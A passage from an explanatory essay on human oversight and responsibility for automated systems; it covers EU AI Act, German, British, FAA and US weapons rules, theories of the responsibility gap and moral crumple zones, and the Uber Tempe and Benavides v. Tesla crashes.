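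The company would appoint an *operations supervisor* responsible for the overall safety and security of its operations. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the drones in the air and intervene where the design allowed it. Despite the title, the operations supervisor would be closer to a manager, and the flight coordinators would do what is usually called supervision. Software would fly the aircraft, so a coordinator might tell a drone to land or return but could not steer it with a joystick.

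The company would have to train these people itself. That makes sense if flying skills matter little in the job, and it would let the company teach what its system requires. But a company that wants to save money would have a reason to train its staff as little as possible. A practical test with simulated failures, like the one Germany requires of assistants, would reduce that risk without bringing back the pilot's certificate. The FAA proposed these roles in 2025, and a final rule may divide the work differently.

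### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that helps diagnose patients, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

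Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For example, a nurse who is allowed to question the software's diagnosis but not to delay treatment lacks the authority to oversee the software.

These articles are better than simply requiring a human in the loop, but they only partly answer Green's objection that people often can't do the oversight that laws expect of them. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still miss most of a system's errors. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or a maximum share of correct outputs that they may overrule. An authority could read "effectively" as requiring such measurements, but a provider could argue that a clear screen and a stop button are enough.

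For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption could therefore remove the second check from the kind of work in which London officers judged far too many matches to be correct.

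Neither article applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

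Even then, driverless vehicles are largely outside this part of the Act. The Bundestag's research service writes that the Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk and imposes strict documentation duties on manufacturers. The effect is mostly indirect, however, because Article 2 excludes vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the Act. The European Commission must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. It does not have to do the same for Article 26, so the operating company's duties towards a shuttle's supervisor will still come mainly from national law.

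### Operator-supervised weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued in January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon is *operator-supervised* if its operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even when the weapon malfunctions. These operators are on the loop, as Patriot crews were when the system ran in automatic mode.

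The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and that target equipment rather than people. These defences have to act fast, so the exemption covers the situations in which an operator has the least time to use her veto, and the veto may be only nominal.

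The directive addresses some of the failures behind the Patriot shootdowns. It requires realistic testing, adequate training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Under such procedures, an order to make launchers ready should not also be an order to fire. But the directive is an internal policy and gives the families of people killed by mistake no claim to compensation.

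The table compares the five sets of rules. It includes maintenance and compensation, on which some of them have little to offer.

| Rules | Who sets the limits | Who maintains the system | Who monitors or intervenes | Qualification | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Manufacturer and keeper, with official approval | Keeper | Technical supervision | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | Keeper and its insurer first |
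| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised self-driving entity, with official approval | Details left largely to regulations | User-in-charge or licensed operating company | Details left largely to regulations | Insurer first |
| US drone proposal | Manufacturer and operating company, under FAA rules | Operating company | Flight coordinator | Company training; no pilot certificate | Left to other laws |
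| EU AI Act | Provider | Provider corrects the system; deployer follows instructions | People the deployer assigns | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | Left to other laws |
| US weapons directive | Defense Department officials and commanders | Military services | Operator | Military training | No compensation rule |

### One shuttle service under German law

Suppose a town's transport company runs four driverless shuttles between the railway station and the hospital. The company is the keeper and employs an engineer as technical supervision. The table shows who has the main duties under the road traffic act and the ordinance, and marks what their provisions on these roles do not settle.

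| Duty | Who has it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the shuttle is safe; write the manual; offer training | Manufacturer, with KBA approval | None obvious |
| Choose the streets | Transport company, with the authority's approval | No definition of "unforeseeable" events |
| Check the shuttle daily and inspect it every 90 days | Transport company, through qualified technicians | Authorities see inspection reports only on request |
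| Notice a failure the shuttle reports | Supervisor | No limit on shuttles per supervisor |
| Notice a failure the shuttle does not report | Nobody specifically | **No duty to watch continuously** |
| Release a manoeuvre | Supervisor or trained assistant | No maximum response time |
| Investigate a stop before restarting | Supervisor | No stated duty to send the result to the manufacturer |
| Remove a stopped shuttle that endangers traffic | Not stated | **The ordinance requires removal "without delay" but names nobody** |
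| Act on a recurring fault | Transport company, under its general duty to keep the shuttle safe | **No number of repeats that requires action** |
| Compensate an injured passenger | Transport company and its insurer | Recovering the cost from the manufacturer may be difficult |

The supervisor may be many kilometres away, so she can't clear the road herself. The company can easily fill the gap over removing the vehicle by naming a recovery crew and setting a deadline for its arrival.

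A recurring fault is harder to deal with. Suppose a shuttle stops at the same hedge on three mornings. Each time, the supervisor checks the pictures, finds no obstacle, records the stop as unnecessary and lets the shuttle continue. She has done what the ordinance requires. After the third stop she tells her manager, who asks a technician to inspect the sensors. The technician finds nothing wrong. If the software is mistaking the hedge for a pedestrian, only the manufacturer can correct it, but the provisions on technical supervision don't require anyone to tell the manufacturer.

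The transport company could still be liable if it did nothing, because a vehicle's keeper must maintain its safety. Manufacturers also have a duty under German product law to watch for dangers in products they have sold. But these general duties don't specify who must act first or how soon. The EU AI Act won't directly cover the shuttle, but it is clearer for the systems it does cover. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If the system breaks the rules, the provider must then correct it.

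Deletion rules may make slow patterns harder to see. The German ordinance requires the keeper to delete maintenance and inspection reports after six months, so with inspections every 90 days, the file holds only about two full inspection reports. If low winter sun causes a fault each December, the keeper will have deleted last winter's reports before the fault returns. The AI Act, by contrast, requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months.

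The transport company could close most of this gap with its own rule. For example, after two unexplained stops at the same place within 30 days, the supervisor would take the shuttle out of service and send her findings to the manufacturer the same day. A named engineer there would have to reply, and the shuttle would not carry passengers until the supervisor had accepted the explanation. The company would need to write the manufacturer's duties into the purchase contract, because it has much less power to insist on a prompt reply once it has paid.

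## Who is held responsible after an accident

German law specifies in advance who must compensate an injured shuttle passenger. Because an insurer can pay when nobody has done anything wrong, the question of blame remains open. A prosecutor has to decide whether anyone is to blame before charging them, and a victim's family will usually want to know too. Writers disagree about blame when software made the last decision before the harm. Some argue that there may be nobody to blame, and others that people tend to blame the wrong person. A third group argues that designers and institutions can ensure that someone is always able to answer for what a system does.

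### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

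This division fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, and this kind of learning inevitably produces some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

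The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and reached a stricter conclusion. His example is an autonomous aircraft that chooses to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft might choose badly, or the commander if she could not control its choice. Blaming the aircraft would be pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He thinks a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers using such weapons unethical.

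One objection is that people choose to sell and use these machines knowing that they will sometimes fail, and can be responsible for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. But he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also argues that knowing, for example, that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will.

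That reply works for single errors but not for decisions about error rates. In another of his examples, the programmers of a lung cancer test accepted more false alarms to miss fewer tumours. They could not predict which healthy patients the test would misdiagnose, but they chose how to balance the two kinds of error. A patient can reasonably ask them to justify that choice.

The responsibility gap is also narrower than it first appears. Neither the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software nor Ford's cruise control changed its own behaviour in service, and Ford's engineers deliberately set the 65 mph cut-off. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a law that makes a vehicle's keeper pay regardless of fault can provide compensation without settling whether anyone deserves blame.

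### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people readily blame an accident on someone who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, so that the technology still appears sound.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspaper headlines still blamed human error, and one article mentioned the poor design of control rooms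 only at the end.

Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the readings as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

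Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. Under US standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the pilot seems to be the only part of the system that malfunctioned. If few people could manage the handover, the resulting accidents would therefore still look like individual human errors.

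Critics could reply that operators do make serious mistakes. Elish herself acknowledges that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, and that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident. She objects that people treat such mistakes as the whole explanation. That is a fair answer, but it makes her claim hard to test, because a test requires an independent judgment of how much blame the operators deserved. Two well-known accidents also can't show how often operators are blamed too much.

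Elish describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known accidents with massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. Technicians had no sign of the malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately, before investigators have had time to examine the design.

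### Two conditions for meaningful human control

If both problems arise because control and responsibility are separated, designers could try to keep them together from the start. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

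*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. One example of a failure is software that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A delivery robot that stops for children only because the children in its training pictures wore bright coats would have the same fault. It might pass every test and then fail to stop for a child in a grey coat.

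*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well but no one meets both conditions. A weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's concern, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

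Responsibility for an accident can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Similarly, pilots should check that a system will let them do their job before they depend on it. But they also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that responsibility may trace back to those people if they failed at their own tasks.

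Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or even to be nearby. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war may satisfy both and still be guilty of a crime.

Critics usually complain that the idea is too vague to use. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, and a driverless taxi's passengers, its owners and nearby pedestrians may want different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that the relevant reasons must depend on the setting. A car must respond to traffic law but not to the laws of war, and a robot in a hospital should respond to signs of distress more readily than one in a shop. They accept that people who agree on the conditions may still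 disagree about whether a particular system meets them.

Other researchers have tried to make the idea more precise. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to remove an ambiguity in the framework so that designers can apply it more easily. Mao and colleagues propose a table in which software designers record where responsibility might be unclear and write a human oversight requirement for each case. Experts gave these requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. But most participants in the study were students, and nobody has yet validated the method in an industrial project.

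### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an operator employed by Uber, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary.

According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2019, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

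With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second in this situation because of concerns about false alarms. By the time the delay ended, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own safety features while it controlled the car. Elish, who wrote before the final report, cites an expectation that the Volvo's emergency braking would have stopped the car in time.

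Uber relied on Vasquez to handle such emergencies. She had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to protect against complacency. Uber recorded its operators on video, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

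In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but did not publicly explain the reasoning in detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

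Matthias's argument fits these events poorly. The braking delay and the assumptions about pedestrians were design choices rather than behavior the car had learned on the road. Several people had some control over the outcome, and the difficulty was dividing responsibility among them.

Elish's account fits better. Soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the operator were possible. Uber had introduced the delay, removed the second operator, left the videos unwatched and given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, which experiments since the 1940s have shown people do badly. Yet only Vasquez faced criminal charges. She did have far more control than the Therac-25 technicians, because watching the road was her main job and she could have put the phone away. She therefore shares the blame, although the criminal case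 left out much of the company's part in the crash.

The car's design failed the tracking condition for meaningful human control because the car did not respond in time to a person in its path. The delay served Uber's interest in avoiding needless braking at the expense of people in the road. The design may also have failed the tracing condition, which required someone at Uber to understand both the software's limits and the operator's likely behaviour, and to accept responsibility for combining them. Engineers could know about the delay and leave emergencies to the operator, while an operator who had made many uneventful trips could come to expect too much of the car.

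### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury had to divide responsibility for another crash between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

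In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million, with Tesla's share at $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in early August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

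Even if the court upholds Tesla's liability, the amount it owes may change. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million ($43 million in compensatory damages plus $129 million in punitive damages). The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensatory damages, or $387 million, well above the $200 million punitive award.

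The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from running on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance, and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash.

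The brief's best technical point is that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and might lead to rear-end collisions. That objection doesn't apply to a driver-facing camera or a limit on where Autopilot works. Cadillac had offered both in Super Cruise since 2017, though they were not yet common. It is harder to know whether they would have saved Benavides Leon. McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, but he might have been less willing to take his eyes off the road if he had known he was driving without Autopilot.

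The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages compare how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, so a company could contribute less than a driver and still deserve punishment. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law is a separate question for the appeals court.

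The division of responsibility also depends on who holds the evidence. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain data from the crash, but an independent researcher retrieved it. A driver's mistake is often obvious from the scene, but the manufacturer's part may be visible only in its own records. If those records are missing, a jury will probably assign too much responsibility to the driver.

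A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, whereas a civil jury can give each party a share of the fault. Because Uber settled, no jury divided responsibility for Herzberg's death between the company and its operator. The different results in Tempe and Miami therefore don't show that Uber was less legally responsible than Tesla.

### How people apportion blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame for such accidents in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in primary control and the other could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. But when a person and a machine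 sharing control both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

The researchers warned that juries might therefore respond too weakly to faulty software, and suggested that national rules might regulate these cars better than verdicts could. The finding is stronger evidence for Elish's concern than a few newspaper headlines, because the experimenters could vary who made the mistake while keeping the rest of the story similar.

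In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid a crash. People may understand how automation affects attention but give that knowledge little weight when they assign blame.

Participants in the experiments judged short written stories and didn't hear lawyers and engineers argue about the design. The Miami jury heard those arguments and assigned a third of the fault to the manufacturer. One verdict can't show that trials correct the bias, since nobody knows what share the same jurors would have chosen after reading a one-page summary. The experiments also can't settle how people should assign blame, because they only measure how people do assign it.

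### Responsibility and the power to prevent harm

One reasonable principle is that people's responsibility should grow with their power to prevent the harm. Punishing someone who could not have prevented an accident is unfair and does not prevent future ones. In Tempe, Vasquez could have protected people near one car, while whoever approved the braking delay could have made every test car that used the software safer. Britain follows similar reasoning in giving a user-in-charge immunity while the car drives itself.

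A person is responsible for an accident only if they had a duty to prevent it as well as the power to do so, and knew about the danger or could have discovered it with reasonable effort. Volvo had the power to prevent the Tempe crash by refusing to sell Uber the car, but few people would blame it. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could reduce its responsibility by avoiding information. Uber's managers may not have known how often their operators used phones, but they could have found out by watching the recordings.

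Responsibility also doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent the way the shares of damages in Miami did. An engineer can be fully responsible for a dangerous setting, and an operator for looking at her phone, without either reducing the other's blame. This removes part of the disagreement with Elish, because investigators can criticise a company's design without excusing the operator.

Engineers and technicians are usually elsewhere when harm occurs, but that is a poor excuse if their work determined what the operator could do. Technicians probably miscalibrated Lion Air 610's sensor a year before the crash, working without written instructions that might have prevented the error. A technician who carefully follows a faulty procedure has less power to prevent harm than the person who wrote it, but one who signs for a test she didn't perform has a great deal of power to prevent it.

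Under this principle, engineers should answer for predictable human mistakes as well as for faulty code. If a design is safe only when someone watches attentively for hours, its engineers should expect attention to lapse. But if an engineer clearly explains the danger of a braking delay and a manager overrules her, the manager is the one with the power to prevent the harm. A company should therefore record who chose each safety-critical setting, what they knew and who objected. Without that record, investigators may be unable to trace the decision to anyone, and the operator may be blamed because her mistake is on video.

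Holding more people responsible does harm if they respond by hiding their mistakes. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Companies could similarly protect employees who report honest errors, while still punishing recklessness and falsified records. A technician who realises she may have left a switch in the wrong position can then have the part recalled before anyone installs it, without fearing that she will lose her job for reporting the mistake.
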